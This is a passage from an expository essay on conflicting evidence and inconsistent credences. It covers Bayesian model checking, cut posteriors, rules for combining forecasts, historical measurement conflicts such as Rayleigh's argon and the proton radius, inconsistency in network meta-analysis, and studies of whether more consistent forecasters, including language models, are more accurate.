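Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov (2006) separated two faults that can be mistaken for each other in Box's check. They first ask whether the data are plausible under at least one value of the unknown quantity. If ten weighings of the parcel are scattered between 5 and 30 kilograms, something is wrong with the description of the scale. If the data pass this test, they then ask whether the prior expectation fits. Ten readings all close to 16 fit the description of the scale's random error but cast doubt on the expectation of 10, although the scale might also be reading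 too high every time.

The hospital can run a similar check on its model of the doctors. If each doctor is 90 per cent likely to be reliable, a reliable doctor's first choice is right 99 per cent of the time, and an unreliable doctor picks at random, then two doctors should name different diseases for about 14 per cent of patients. Under this model, the chance that they disagree about ten of the next twenty is roughly 1 in 6,000. If they do, somebody should check those patients' files, and may find that many of the patients had two diseases.

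Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in 2013 that good Bayesian practice means building a model, working out its consequences, and revising it when data simulated from the fitted model differ from the real data in some important respect. Updating alone can only shift probability among the models already under consideration. They see model checking as closer to Popper's severe tests than to the usual picture of a Bayesian who only updates.

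This argument seriously limits the claim that modelling the sources is enough, but it isn't an argument for inconsistent credences. The clerk and the hospital each have a consistent model and a separate record of the data, and they regularly compare the two. An agent that kept only its updated credences would have nothing to compare them with. The check doesn't provide a replacement for the model, and a low probability can be bad luck, particularly if someone has tried many checks and reported the worst.

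### Cutting feedback

An analyst may still need a whole model after a check shows that one part of it is bad. In Martyn Plummer's standard example, one part, or module, uses surveys to estimate how many women in each of 13 countries carry high-risk strains of human papillomavirus. The other module relates those infection rates to cases of cervical cancer. If the assumed relation is wrong, full Bayesian updating will shift the estimated infection rates away from the survey data to fit the cancer figures.

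"Cutting feedback" prevents this. Let φ be the infection rates, z the surveys, η the relation between infection and cancer, and w the cancer figures. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) gives Plummer's definition,

p_cut(φ, η | z, w) = p(φ | z) × p(η | φ, w).

Full updating would replace p(φ | z) with p(φ | z, w). In the cut version, the cancer figures can't affect the infection rates, so the results of the first analysis stay unchanged, as *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data* (2025) points out. Uncertainty about the infection rates still carries over to the estimated relation.

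A cut is also common in studies with missing data. Researchers often fill the gaps using one model and then analyse the completed data with another. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation in Bayesian Two-Step Procedures* (2025) treats this as a cut because the second model, a regression, can't change how the first fills the gaps.

The result is a proper joint distribution, so the analyst's credences are consistent at any one moment. But the analyst has deliberately ignored what w implies about φ. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) states, "This is not Bayesian inference". It also notes that cutting may discard useful information from the flawed module, especially when the trusted module has little data of its own.

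A simple case shows when a cut reduces error. Suppose a trusted measurement of φ has a variance of 4, and a suspect one has a variance of 1 but also an unknown bias. Full updating ignores the bias and gives the suspect measurement 80 per cent of the weight, a cut gives it none, and a compromise gives it 40 per cent. The table shows the average squared error of each method.

| Bias of the suspect measurement | Full updating | Cut | Compromise |
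|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 4.00 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 11.04 | 4.00 | 4.16 |

The cut beats full updating only if the suspect measurement's bias is larger than about 2.2 times its stated standard deviation. With a bias of twice the standard deviation, the cut, which ignores that measurement, is still the worst of the three choices. The compromise is always the best choice or close to it.

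Statisticians call such compromises semi-modular inference. They raise the suspect module's contribution to a power between 0 (a cut) and 1 (full updating). The compromise in the table uses a power of 1/6, which gives the suspect measurement a sixth of its full weight as evidence. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) extends the method to copula models, which describe how each variable varies on its own and, separately, how the variables move together. Without the method, an error in describing one variable could distort the estimated connection between them.

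The power works much like a confidence weight in a PDG. Both are hard to choose because the best value depends on the bias, which the analyst doesn't know. Cutting also relies on the analyst's judgment about which module to trust, and doesn't test that judgment. To see the conflict, an analyst has to calculate φ with and without the suspect module and compare the answers. If they publish only the cut version, readers won't learn that the cancer figures supported a different estimate.

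### Which rule suits which sources

The two doctors, the parcel and the infection rates need different treatment because their sources are related differently to the truth and to each other. *Reliability and Dependence in the Combination of Evidence* (Pichon, 2024) presents extensions of Dempster's rule for sources that are unreliable or dependent. Tammet and colleagues go further and work out, for a dozen or so rules, the situation in which each gives exactly the right probability. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, five of the rules give the following results.

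| What the two numbers are | Correct rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of a claim under two equally likely readings of a question | Average | 0.55 |
| Probabilities from independent evidence, each starting from 0.5 | Multiply the odds | 0.63 |
| The same, but each source has doubled its log-odds through overconfidence | Average the log-odds | 0.57 |
| Chances that two independent attempts succeed, when one success is enough | 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.86 |
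| The same, but the better attempt succeeds whenever the worse one does | Maximum | 0.80 |

Averaging is right for a question about "Cambridge" when nobody knows whether it means the English city or the one in Massachusetts. It is also right for the collector who has a piece of jade from one of the two dealers but doesn't know which. The same is true for Zadeh's doctors if one of them has read the wrong patient's file and nobody can tell which. The average of their opinions is 0.495 for meningitis, 0.495 for concussion and 0.01 for the tumour.

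Tammet and colleagues used a betting game to measure how much a player loses by choosing the wrong rule. In each round, a player divides all their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the combined probability, and doubles whatever was on the right answer. When the sources had independent evidence, a player who averaged lost 0.089 bits per round compared with one who multiplied the odds. After 100 rounds, the averaging player has about 1/478 of the other's money. When the sources described alternative readings, the player who multiplied the odds lost 0.085 bits per round compared with the one who averaged.

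Averaging the probabilities, averaging the log-odds and multiplying the odds all give a result above one half exactly when the two reports add up to more than 1. Counting only right and wrong answers at a threshold of one half would therefore show no difference between the three methods.

Partly shared evidence is harder to handle. When each source had one observation of its own and one in common with the other, the best single adjustment to the log-odds still left a gap of 0.044 bits per round. The agent has to know which evidence the sources share. Suppose two arguments for a conclusion each need two premises, one of them shared, and every premise holds independently with probability 0.9. Each argument then holds with probability 0.81. Treating the arguments as independent gives a 0.96 chance that at least one holds, but the true figure is 0.81 + 0.81 − 0.9³, or 0.89. With three or more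 arguments, the calculation generally needs the full list of premises behind each one, not just the amount of overlap between each pair. Hunter and Nuseibeh's labels, which link every conclusion to the statements behind it, would supply that list.

Tammet and colleagues assume that the agent already knows how its sources are related, and they leave open how it could find out. An agent facing an unexplained conflict usually doesn't know. It may average reports of 0.3 and 0.8 to get 0.55, then discover that the two sources had independent evidence. It can then change its answer to 0.63, but only if it kept both reports.

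## What conflicts between measurements have turned out to mean

Keeping both reports is worthwhile only if the agent eventually learns something from the conflict between them. Scientists have recorded conflicts between measurements for well over a century, and in several cases they later found the cause.

Two measurements of the same quantity can differ by chance because each has some error. Physicists therefore divide the gap by the combined error and give the result in standard deviations. If they have estimated the errors correctly, a gap of at least two standard deviations arises by chance about once in 20 comparisons, and a gap of at least five about once in 1.7 million. A scientist who accepts two results more than five standard deviations apart is in much the same position as the collector with the two jade dealers.

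### Two weights for nitrogen

In the early 1890s, the physicist Lord Rayleigh weighed nitrogen in a glass globe. He first used ammonia to remove the oxygen from air, and got several results that agreed. He then tried the older method of removing it with red-hot copper, expecting the same weight. As Rayleigh recalled in *Argon* (1895), the gas from the copper method was heavier by one part in a thousand.

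Rayleigh regarded the difference between the two nitrogen densities "only with disgust and impatience" and asked the readers of *Nature* for help. In that letter, *Density of Nitrogen* (1892), he ruled out the obvious impurities. Leftover oxygen could explain the heavier gas only if it made up about 1 per cent of it, and he could detect none. Hydrogen could have made the lighter gas too light, so he added some to a sample and found that his apparatus removed it.

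Rayleigh then tried to make the discrepancy larger. In the ammonia method, about a seventh of the nitrogen came from the ammonia and the rest from the air. When he used pure oxygen instead of air, all the nitrogen came from the ammonia, and the discrepancy grew about fivefold. He confirmed the result with nitrogen from other chemical compounds.

| Source of the nitrogen | Weight in the globe (grams) |
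|---|---|
| Air, oxygen removed with hot copper | 2.3103 |
| Air, oxygen removed with hot iron | 2.3100 |
| Air, oxygen removed with ferrous hydrate | 2.3102 |
| Nitric oxide | 2.3001 |
| Nitrous oxide | 2.2990 |
| Ammonium nitrite, purified at red heat | 2.2987 |
| Ammonium nitrite, purified cold | 2.2987 |
| Urea | 2.2985 |

Nitrogen from air averages 2.3102 grams, and nitrogen from compounds averages 2.2990 grams. The gap of 11 milligrams is about 37 times the error expected from the scatter within each group.

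Averaging Rayleigh's two figures would have given 2.3046 grams, which is not the weight of any gas he put in the globe. Anyone who saw only that average would have had no reason to suspect that the "nitrogen" in air was nitrogen mixed with argon.

Rayleigh first leaned towards the idea that some of the nitrogen from compounds had split into single atoms. But single atoms should have recombined, and the gas weighed the same after eight months. He and the chemist William Ramsay then used electric sparks and hot magnesium to remove the nitrogen from atmospheric "nitrogen", which left an unknown gas that they named argon. Ramsay found that argon was 19.9 times as dense as hydrogen, while nitrogen is 14 times as dense. At those densities, about 1.2 per cent of argon would account for the extra weight, and Rayleigh put the actual proportion at about 1 per cent.

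Henry Cavendish had come across the same gas over a century earlier. He also removed nitrogen with sparks, and noted that a residue of about 1/120 remained. When Rayleigh asked a colleague what anyone had done about the question since, the colleague doubted that anyone had done much. Popper might have predicted that the anomaly would go unresolved for so long.

### The radius of the proton

Physicists can measure the radius of the proton's electric charge by scattering electrons off protons. They can also measure the light that hydrogen absorbs, because the proton's size slightly shifts the electron's energy levels. In 2010, a team in Switzerland announced a measurement that used muonic hydrogen, in which a muon replaces the electron. A muon is about 200 times as heavy as an electron and orbits about 200 times closer to the proton, so the proton's size shifts its energy levels far more. *The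 Proton Radius Puzzle* (Miller, 2026) reports that the team found a radius of 0.84184 ± 0.00067 femtometres (millionths of a billionth of a metre), about 4 per cent below the accepted value.

The accepted value of the proton radius made the correct one harder to find. *Laser Spectroscopy of Muonic Atoms and Ions* (2016) explains that earlier searches for the muonic signal failed because physicists had used the accepted radius to decide where to tune their lasers.

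The Committee on Data for Science and Technology (CODATA) recommends values for the physical constants. At each revision, or "adjustment", its Task Group looks for the set of values that best fits many measurements at once. The group had to decide whether to include the muonic result.

| Adjustment | Muonic hydrogen | Recommended radius (fm) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Left out | 0.8775 ± 0.0051 |
| 2014 | Left out | 0.8751 ± 0.0061 |
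| 2018 | Included | 0.8414 ± 0.0019 |
| 2022 | Included | 0.84075 ± 0.00064 |

The Task Group explains each decision in a report called *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*. The report on the 2010 adjustment (2012) put the gap at seven standard deviations. In a trial calculation that included the muonic radius, the constant that sets the strength of electromagnetism differed by 3.4 standard deviations from its recommended value. The Task Group decided it was too early to include the new result.

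Mohr, Newell and Taylor (2015) again left the muonic result out of the 2014 adjustment. Newell, who chaired the Task Group, wrote that the conflict was still a puzzle and that the muonic value was more than ten times as precise as the value from other methods. By the 2018 adjustment, new measurements of ordinary hydrogen had "partially resolved" the puzzle, according to Tiesinga, Mohr and colleagues (2022), and the muonic result was included. The report on the 2022 adjustment (2024) still described the puzzle as "not yet over". Without the muonic data, the proton radius would have been 0.8529 ± 0.0043 fm, 2.8 standard deviations from the muonic value. The Task Group also multiplied the uncertainties of the conflicting data by about 1.7. This is like lowering every confidence weight in a probabilistic dependency graph, since it reduces trust in all the sources without deciding which of them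 is wrong.

*Sub-part-per-trillion test of the Standard Model with atomic hydrogen* (Maisenbacher, Wirthl and colleagues, February 2026) reported a proton radius of 0.8406 ± 0.0015 fm from ordinary hydrogen. This agrees almost exactly with the current muonic value, 0.84060 ± 0.00039 fm, and is 5.5 standard deviations from CODATA's 2014 value. Miller considers the puzzle solved. CODATA's 2022 figure remains the official one, and *Physical Constants* (Robinson and Zyla, May 2026) still took most of its values from the 2022 adjustment.

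Some smaller conflicts remain. *Precision Spectroscopy of 2S-nS Transitions in Atomic Hydrogen* (2026) reports a proton radius that agrees with CODATA's but is about 2.5 standard deviations from the same team's earlier result. The radii from the two most recent large electron-proton scattering experiments differ by about three standard deviations. CODATA leaves out scattering results because different analyses of the same data give different radii.

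The conflict once seemed likely to lead to a major discovery, and theorists proposed new particles that would affect muons and electrons differently, but nobody has found any. Miller thinks physicists were too confident in the old value, although he doesn't trace it to a single mistake. They had treated 15 hydrogen measurements as independent, even though they had combined nearly all of them with the same measurement of one other transition. *Precision spectroscopy of the 2S-nP transitions in atomic hydrogen* (2025) points out that many of the measurements did not individually conflict with the muonic value, and that the conflict became clear only when physicists averaged them.

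Repairing the inconsistency immediately would have worked well here. Weighting the 2010 value and the muonic value by their stated precision gives 0.842 fm, very close to the current figure. The Task Group left the muonic result out, and the radius it recommended was wrong by about seven times its stated error in 2010 and about six times in 2014. But it also published the conflict, which gave other physicists a reason to measure hydrogen again.

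### Neutrinos that seemed to beat light

Weighting measurements by their stated precision would have failed badly in the case of OPERA, a particle detector under a mountain in Italy. In September 2011, its team announced that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres from CERN had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 7.4 nanoseconds. The result conflicted with the theory of relativity by six standard deviations.

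OPERA's measurement was about ten times as precise as earlier accelerator measurements. An average weighted by precision would therefore have given it about 99 per cent of the weight and implied that neutrinos travel faster than light. A supernova seen in 1987 also provided contrary evidence, because its neutrinos reached Earth within hours of its light after travelling for some 168,000 years. Those neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, but at the speed OPERA reported they would have arrived about four years early.

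The team published the anomaly and asked other physicists to look for a mistake. They also repeated the measurement with shorter neutrino pulses, which again seemed to arrive early, by about 62 nanoseconds. This agreement was weak evidence because both measurements used the same timing equipment. In early 2012, the team found a badly connected optical fibre that had delayed a timing signal by about 73 nanoseconds, and a faulty clock whose smaller error had partly cancelled the delay. *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) credits physicists at a neighbouring detector, LVD, with measuring the timing shift between the two detectors.

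The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) reports an arrival time compatible with the speed of light. In a new run in May 2012, the OPERA team found a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds from the arrival time expected at light speed, with a statistical error of 0.4 and a systematic error of 3.0. The team learned nothing new about neutrinos from the earlier conflict with the speed of light, but while investigating it they found two faults that would have spoiled their later timing measurements.

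### The expansion of the universe

Astronomers do not yet know why they get conflicting values for the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding today. They measure it in kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years).

| Method | Year | Hubble constant |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmic microwave background, interpreted with the standard cosmological model | 2025 | 67.24 ± 0.35 |
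| Network of several local distance indicators (H0DN) | 2026 | 73.5 ± 0.81 |
| Cepheid stars and supernovae, with the Webb telescope (SH0ES) | 2025 | 73.49 ± 0.93 |
| Red giant stars and supernovae, with the Hubble and Webb telescopes (CCHP) | 2025 | 70.4 ± 1.9 |

The local methods mostly use a "distance ladder". Astronomers measure a few nearby distances geometrically, use them to work out the true brightness of certain stars, and then use those stars to work out the true brightness of supernovae, which are visible much further away. The microwave background is light from the early universe, so calculating today's expansion rate from it requires a model of how the universe has changed since then.

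*Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (2026) reports a gap of 7.1 standard deviations between the H0DN value and the microwave background value, but also reports that astronomers have not reached a consensus on the distance ladder. The red giant result is about one and a half standard deviations from either value. According to *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (2026), the main question for the past decade or more has been whether small biases enter where one rung of the ladder meets the next. The gap is about 9 per cent, so a bias of 1 per cent would not be enough to explain it.

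One suspected cause of the conflict was light from neighbouring stars, which can make a Cepheid look too bright in crowded parts of a galaxy. *Dissecting the Hubble tension* (2026) reports that sharper images from the Webb telescope confirmed the earlier brightness measurements and ruled out crowding as the cause.

Other methods avoid the ladder. When a galaxy's gravity bends a quasar's light along several paths, the same flicker reaches us at different times, and the delays can be used to calculate the distances involved. *TDCOSMO 2026* (2026) uses such delays to measure the Hubble constant to within 3 per cent. That result alone is not precise enough to settle the question, but a companion paper with the same main title combines it with other independent measurements of the nearby universe. Even without the ladder, the combinations differ by at least 2.7 standard deviations from the value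 implied by the Planck satellite's observations of the microwave background.

A fault in the ladder alone therefore seems less likely than it once did. If the standard model lacks an ingredient, such as a form of dark energy that acted only in the early universe, both sets of measurements could be right, as both jade dealers were. But the size of the gap does not show that an ingredient is missing. The proton conflict also reached seven standard deviations and OPERA's reached six, because standard deviations include only the errors that scientists know about. An average weighted by precision would give 68.2 ± 0.3, which is below the local network's value by more than six of that network's standard deviations.

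### Why famous cases mislead

These four conflicts are famous because much seemed to depend on them, which makes them a poor guide to what conflicts usually mean. According to an editor's note to Rayleigh's lecture, scientists who track down such a discrepancy usually find only a flaw in one of the methods, and the result is often not worth publishing.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 conflicts between measurements lead to a discovery. If people remember all 10 of those but only one in a hundred of the rest, they will remember about 20 conflicts, about half of which led to a discovery. Someone who learned about conflicts from the history of science would then overestimate how often they lead to discoveries by a factor of about 50.

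The selection can also work in the other direction. If Rayleigh had averaged his two weights, there would have been no story to tell, and nobody can count the discoveries that scientists have lost this way. A fair estimate needs a large set of conflicts collected without regard to how interesting they were. Medical researchers have come closest to providing such a set.

### Direct and indirect comparisons of treatments

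Suppose doctors want to know whether treatment A is better than treatment B. Trials that compare A with B provide direct evidence. If some trials compare A with C and others compare B with C, the difference between the two results provides indirect evidence. Network meta-analysis combines both kinds of evidence for a whole set of treatments. *A Primer on Network Meta-Analysis for Dental Research* calls the evidence inconsistent if the direct and indirect results disagree.

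The usual measure of effect is the logarithm of the odds ratio. In the example below, a negative number means the first treatment in the pair has lower odds of death.

| Comparison | Log odds ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A with C | −0.40 | 0.15 |
| B with C | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| A with B, indirect | −0.40 − (−0.50) = 0.10 | 0.25 |
| A with B, direct | −0.50 | 0.20 |

According to the direct evidence, A reduces the odds of death by 39 per cent compared with B, but according to the indirect evidence, it increases them by 11 per cent. To test for inconsistency, researchers divide the gap between the two log odds ratios, 0.60, by its standard error, √(0.20² + 0.25²), or 0.32, which gives 1.87. The result would have to exceed 1.96 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the test does not detect a conflict.

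The test has low power, meaning it often misses real conflicts. If the true gap in this example were 0.60, the test would detect it less than half the time. Pooling the two results gives a log odds ratio of −0.27 with a standard error of 0.16. The direct evidence for A is statistically significant by itself, but the pooled result is not.

Song, Xiong and colleagues (2011), in *Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions*, applied this test to 112 sets of trials with almost 480,000 patients. They found a significant conflict in 16 sets (14 per cent), when chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. In one case, the direct and indirect results were both significant but favoured opposite treatments. Pooling also had the effect seen in the example, as 14 of 39 significant direct results were no longer significant after Song and colleagues added the indirect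 evidence.

Chance, badly run trials and real differences between patients can all produce such conflicts. Dias, Welton and colleagues (2011), in *Inconsistency in Networks of Evidence Based on Randomised Controlled Trials*, attribute them to effect modifiers, characteristics that change how well a treatment works. If A works better in older patients, for example, and the trials of A against C enrolled mostly younger ones, the conflict comes from a variable the analysis left out. But Song and colleagues also found more conflicts when outcomes were subjective, which suggests that some came from biased trials. Their survey measured how often conflicts occur but did not determine how often each explanation was correct.

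### False alarms and missed conflicts

In 2013, Veroniki and other researchers found conflicts in about one in eight of the 40 networks they examined. Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues tested 201 networks, each as a whole, in *Prevalence of evidence of inconsistency and its association with network structural characteristics* (2021). They found significant conflict in 28 networks (14 per cent), and in 39 when they used a looser significance threshold of 10 per cent.

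Some of those 28 are false alarms, and the test missed other conflicts. If p is the true proportion of inconsistent networks, then

0.14 = p × power + (1 − p) × 0.05.

Veroniki and colleagues assume that the test's power is between 50 and 80 per cent, which implies that between 12 and 20 per cent of the networks are inconsistent, with the higher share at the lower power. On those assumptions, eight or nine of the 28 alarms were false, and the test missed between five and 20 real conflicts. The estimated share depends heavily on the power, and the same equation would put it at 60 per cent if the power were only 20 per cent.

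Spineli (2025), in *Inconsistency was more prevalent than reported*, used relative entropy to try to avoid the problem of low power. She treats the direct and indirect estimates as normal distributions, and her index is the average of the relative entropy from each to the other. She counts a conflict as material if the index is at least 0.64. In the example above, it is 3.7. She found material conflict in 81 per cent of 57 networks, whereas the standard method found conflict in 18 per cent.

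The 81 per cent is probably too high an estimate of how often treatments' effects really conflict, because the index also rises when one estimate is more precise than the other. If the two estimates are identical but one has r times the variance of the other, the index is (r + 1/r − 2)/4, which passes 0.64 when r is about 4.3. Song and colleagues note that, for the same number of patients, an indirect comparison has about four times the variance of a direct one, which alone gives an index of 0.56.

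The 18 per cent is also weak evidence. Spineli counted a network as inconsistent if any of its comparisons showed a conflict, and half the networks had at least three comparisons to test. The standard method found conflict in only 17 of the 404 individual comparisons (4 per cent), no more than would be expected from false alarms. The surveys by Song and Veroniki are better evidence that real conflicts exist and probably affect at least one network in ten.

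Researchers can't reliably predict where the conflicts will be, so they have to calculate both results and compare them. Xiong, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues (2013), in *Overall similarity and consistency assessment scores are not sufficiently accurate*, found that scoring how similar the trials looked was a poor way to identify the comparisons that would disagree.

*Evaluating the Quality of Evidence from a Network Meta-Analysis* advises researchers not to pool the evidence if the conflict is important, and to use a model that allows for inconsistency if it is small or moderate. Veroniki and colleagues report that the share of network meta-analyses using appropriate tests for inconsistency rose from 14 per cent in 2006 to 74 per cent in 2015, although some reviewers still pool evidence without testing it, or after finding a conflict. Many conflicts go undetected because reviewers never make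 the indirect comparison. Of the 85 reviews that Song and colleagues took from the Cochrane Database, a large collection of medical reviews, only 13 included it. The other 72 contained the necessary data, but the reviewers had not done the calculation that would have shown whether the evidence conflicted.

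## Whether more consistent forecasters are more accurate

Like the medical reviewers, people who use forecasts can look for conflicts without collecting new data. They can check today whether a forecaster's probabilities for events in 2028 are consistent, even though they can't score those forecasts until then. If consistent forecasters are usually more accurate, this check would help people decide whom to trust long before they know the outcomes.

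Even if more consistent forecasters are more accurate, it doesn't follow that making a forecaster consistent would make them more accurate. Students who spell badly may also know less history, but correcting their spelling wouldn't teach them history. The accuracy theorems don't establish whether an inconsistent agent is less accurate than another agent, or whether the guaranteed gain in accuracy is large enough to notice.

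### Weighting people by their consistency

Early studies found no reliable relationship between people's consistency and their accuracy. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to small samples and mismatched measures. The early researchers squared errors in accuracy, so errors in either direction counted, but let opposite errors in consistency cancel out. Someone whose probabilities for a claim and its negation added to 1.2 on one topic and 0.8 on another would have looked perfectly consistent. Later studies did find a relationship. For example, "superforecasters", the top 2 per cent in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, were more consistent than other forecasters.

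Other researchers have used inconsistency to combine forecasts. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* addresses the problem that a simple average works properly only if every expert is consistent and answers every question. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* describes a test on nearly half a million estimates that roughly 16,000 people made about the 2008 American presidential election. Making the estimates consistent worked better when more credible forecasters also got more weight.

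In 2013, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues reported in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* that adjusting and weighting together improved on a simple average by up to 30 per cent. In one of their data sets, 58 psychology students gave probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 topics. On the moon landings, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was.

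Suppose a student gives Armstrong a probability of 0.8, Aldrin 0.3 and "either" 0.9. The first two should add up to the third, but they exceed it by 0.2. The nearest consistent answers are about 0.73, 0.23 and 0.97, at a distance of 0.115 from the student's own. One of the formulas that Collins and colleagues compare gives the student a weight of e^(−10 × 0.115), or about 0.32, so the student's adjusted answers count about a third as much as those of someone who was consistent from the start.

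Collins and colleagues reanalysed the students' answers to isolate the effect of weighting, making everyone's answers consistent before comparing weighted and unweighted averages. Weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4 per cent, but that was with the best of many combinations of formula, strength and group size. Someone who had to choose a combination in advance should expect a smaller reduction.

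The weights helped more when the students found it harder to be consistent. Thirty students saw one statement from each topic before returning to any topic, so they answered about 60 other questions between related ones. The other 28 saw each topic's statements together. Spacing the statements out made consistency a better sign of knowledge, because someone who is guessing can easily make the numbers add up only when related statements appear together. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give consistent answers in either case.

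A person can be consistent and ignorant. People who have no idea whether a claim is true often give both the claim and its negation a probability of 0.5, which is consistent. Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they ignored that pair and checked only whether the probability that Armstrong was first on the moon and the probability that Aldrin was first added up to the probability that either was. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything fails this check, because 0.5 + 0.5 is not 0.5. But someone who is wrongly certain that Aldrin was first can pass both checks.

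Collins and colleagues also used data from 2,858 people who estimated probabilities about two imaginary species of turtle. Participants were told, for example, how common each species was and how often each carried a certain gene, and then estimated how likely a turtle with the gene was to belong to each species. Weighting by consistency reduced the error by up to 38.0 per cent. This is weaker evidence about truth-seeking in general, because the correct answers followed from the given numbers by Bayes' rule, so being consistent with those numbers was almost the same as being right.

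Four participants answered 0.5 to every question, so they were consistent by accident. With the strongest weighting, the error grew slightly with group size, because larger groups were more likely to include one of these four, whose answers then got a high weight.

### Economists and prostate cancer

The best-known result on the other side comes from *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016). An interviewer approached men at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association and offered them three dollars or a Swiss chocolate bar to answer questions about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. Of the 133 men who took part, 123 were economists, so most had presumably studied Bayes' rule.

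The men estimated how likely someone with a positive test is to have cancer, and how likely someone with cancer is to test positive. By Bayes' rule,

P(cancer | positive) / P(positive | cancer) = P(cancer) / P(positive).

The interviewer supplied the two probabilities on the right, so Berg and colleagues could measure how far each man's answers were from the required ratio. They measured accuracy by comparing the men's estimates of the lifetime risks of getting and dying from prostate cancer with published figures. The average estimate of the risk of getting it was 0.27, while the published figure was 0.177.

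The consistent men were, if anything, less accurate. An earlier version, *Does Consistency Predict Accuracy of Beliefs?* (2010), called them "substantially less accurate". The researchers calculate that their survey would have had a 96.7 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 1/3 between inconsistency and inaccuracy. By the same formula, it would have had only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, so the survey is good evidence against a strong relationship but not against a modest one.

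This result is compatible with the students' results, because Berg and colleagues measured consistency and accuracy on different questions. Collins and colleagues tried weighting each student's answer on one topic by their consistency on the other 59. This gave only small gains when related statements were far apart, and almost none when they came together, as the economists' questions did. The economists' check was also easy to pass without knowing much about the test. The published values for the two conditional probabilities are 0.34 and 0.68, but a man who answered 0.1 and 0.2 would have had the same ratio of one half.

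Berg and colleagues also found no evidence that inconsistency affected whether the men had taken the PSA test. But only 36 per cent of those who answered said they had weighed the test's pros and cons, while 58 per cent of the men said a doctor had influenced them. Inconsistent beliefs can't do much harm to people who leave the decision to their doctor, so the survey provides little evidence about people who do act on their own probabilities.

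In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2015), Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig searched the existing literature for losses caused by incoherence. According to a summary titled *Does Logically Incoherent Decision-Making Really Have Negative Consequences?*, Gigerenzer concludes that the findings do not support the assumption that inconsistency is harmful, and that a definition of rationality should take context into account.

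The summary's example is a patient who reacts differently to a 90 per cent success rate and a 10 per cent failure rate. This patient's credences may be consistent, since 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 1. Only the reaction changes, so evidence that such reactions do little harm wouldn't show that inconsistent credences are harmless. A lack of recorded losses is also weak evidence of harmlessness if few researchers have tried to measure them, and Berg and colleagues found surprisingly little work on the subject.

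### Consistency checks for language models

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of related questions in separate conversations, which would be too tiring for a student. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used this approach to run ten kinds of consistency check. They started with 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a program had written from news articles, all about events that took place after the models' training data ended. They then generated related questions, such as the negation of a question or a combination of two.

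They measure inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. The trader changes each probability and, for each change, receives the logarithm of the new probability of the actual outcome divided by the old one. If the agent has credences of 0.2 in E and 0.7 in not-E, the trader would move them to about 0.247 and 0.753 and earn 0.0135 in total, whether or not E is true. For a claim and its negation, this formula is the same as the one for the inconsistency of a PDG with two equally trusted sources. In this example, one source would give E a probability of 0.2 and the other would give it 0.3.

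Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly the profit allowed by credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a claim and its negation. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1 from a total of 1, but they allow a profit of 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to errors near certainty.

They then calculated the correlation between each kind of inconsistency and the models' Brier scores. In the table, a correlation near 1 means that less consistent models were also less accurate, and a negative correlation means the opposite. The third column gives the result for a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question.

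| Check | What consistency requires | Always 0.5 | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | Same probability for both wordings | Passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Either | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | Passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Split | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | Fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
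| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | The same rule for three claims | Fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten checks together | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The correlation of 0.92 is impressive, but it is the highest of many, and Paleka and colleagues tested only eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. All ten consistency checks together correlated only slightly better with the Brier scores than this exam did.

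The conditional checks tracked accuracy much better than the exam did, and the students' results suggest why. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything passes seven of the ten checks, including the four that the table leaves out. On the news questions, the three checks that this forecaster fails had the three highest correlations with accuracy. The pattern is less clear on the website questions, where the split check had a correlation of only 0.20. Still, a check seems to be a better guide to accuracy if an ignorant forecaster can't pass it easily.

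OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58 per cent of the negation checks on the website questions. The small gaps in Potash's test suggest that newer models do better on at least some checks.

### Forcing a model to be consistent

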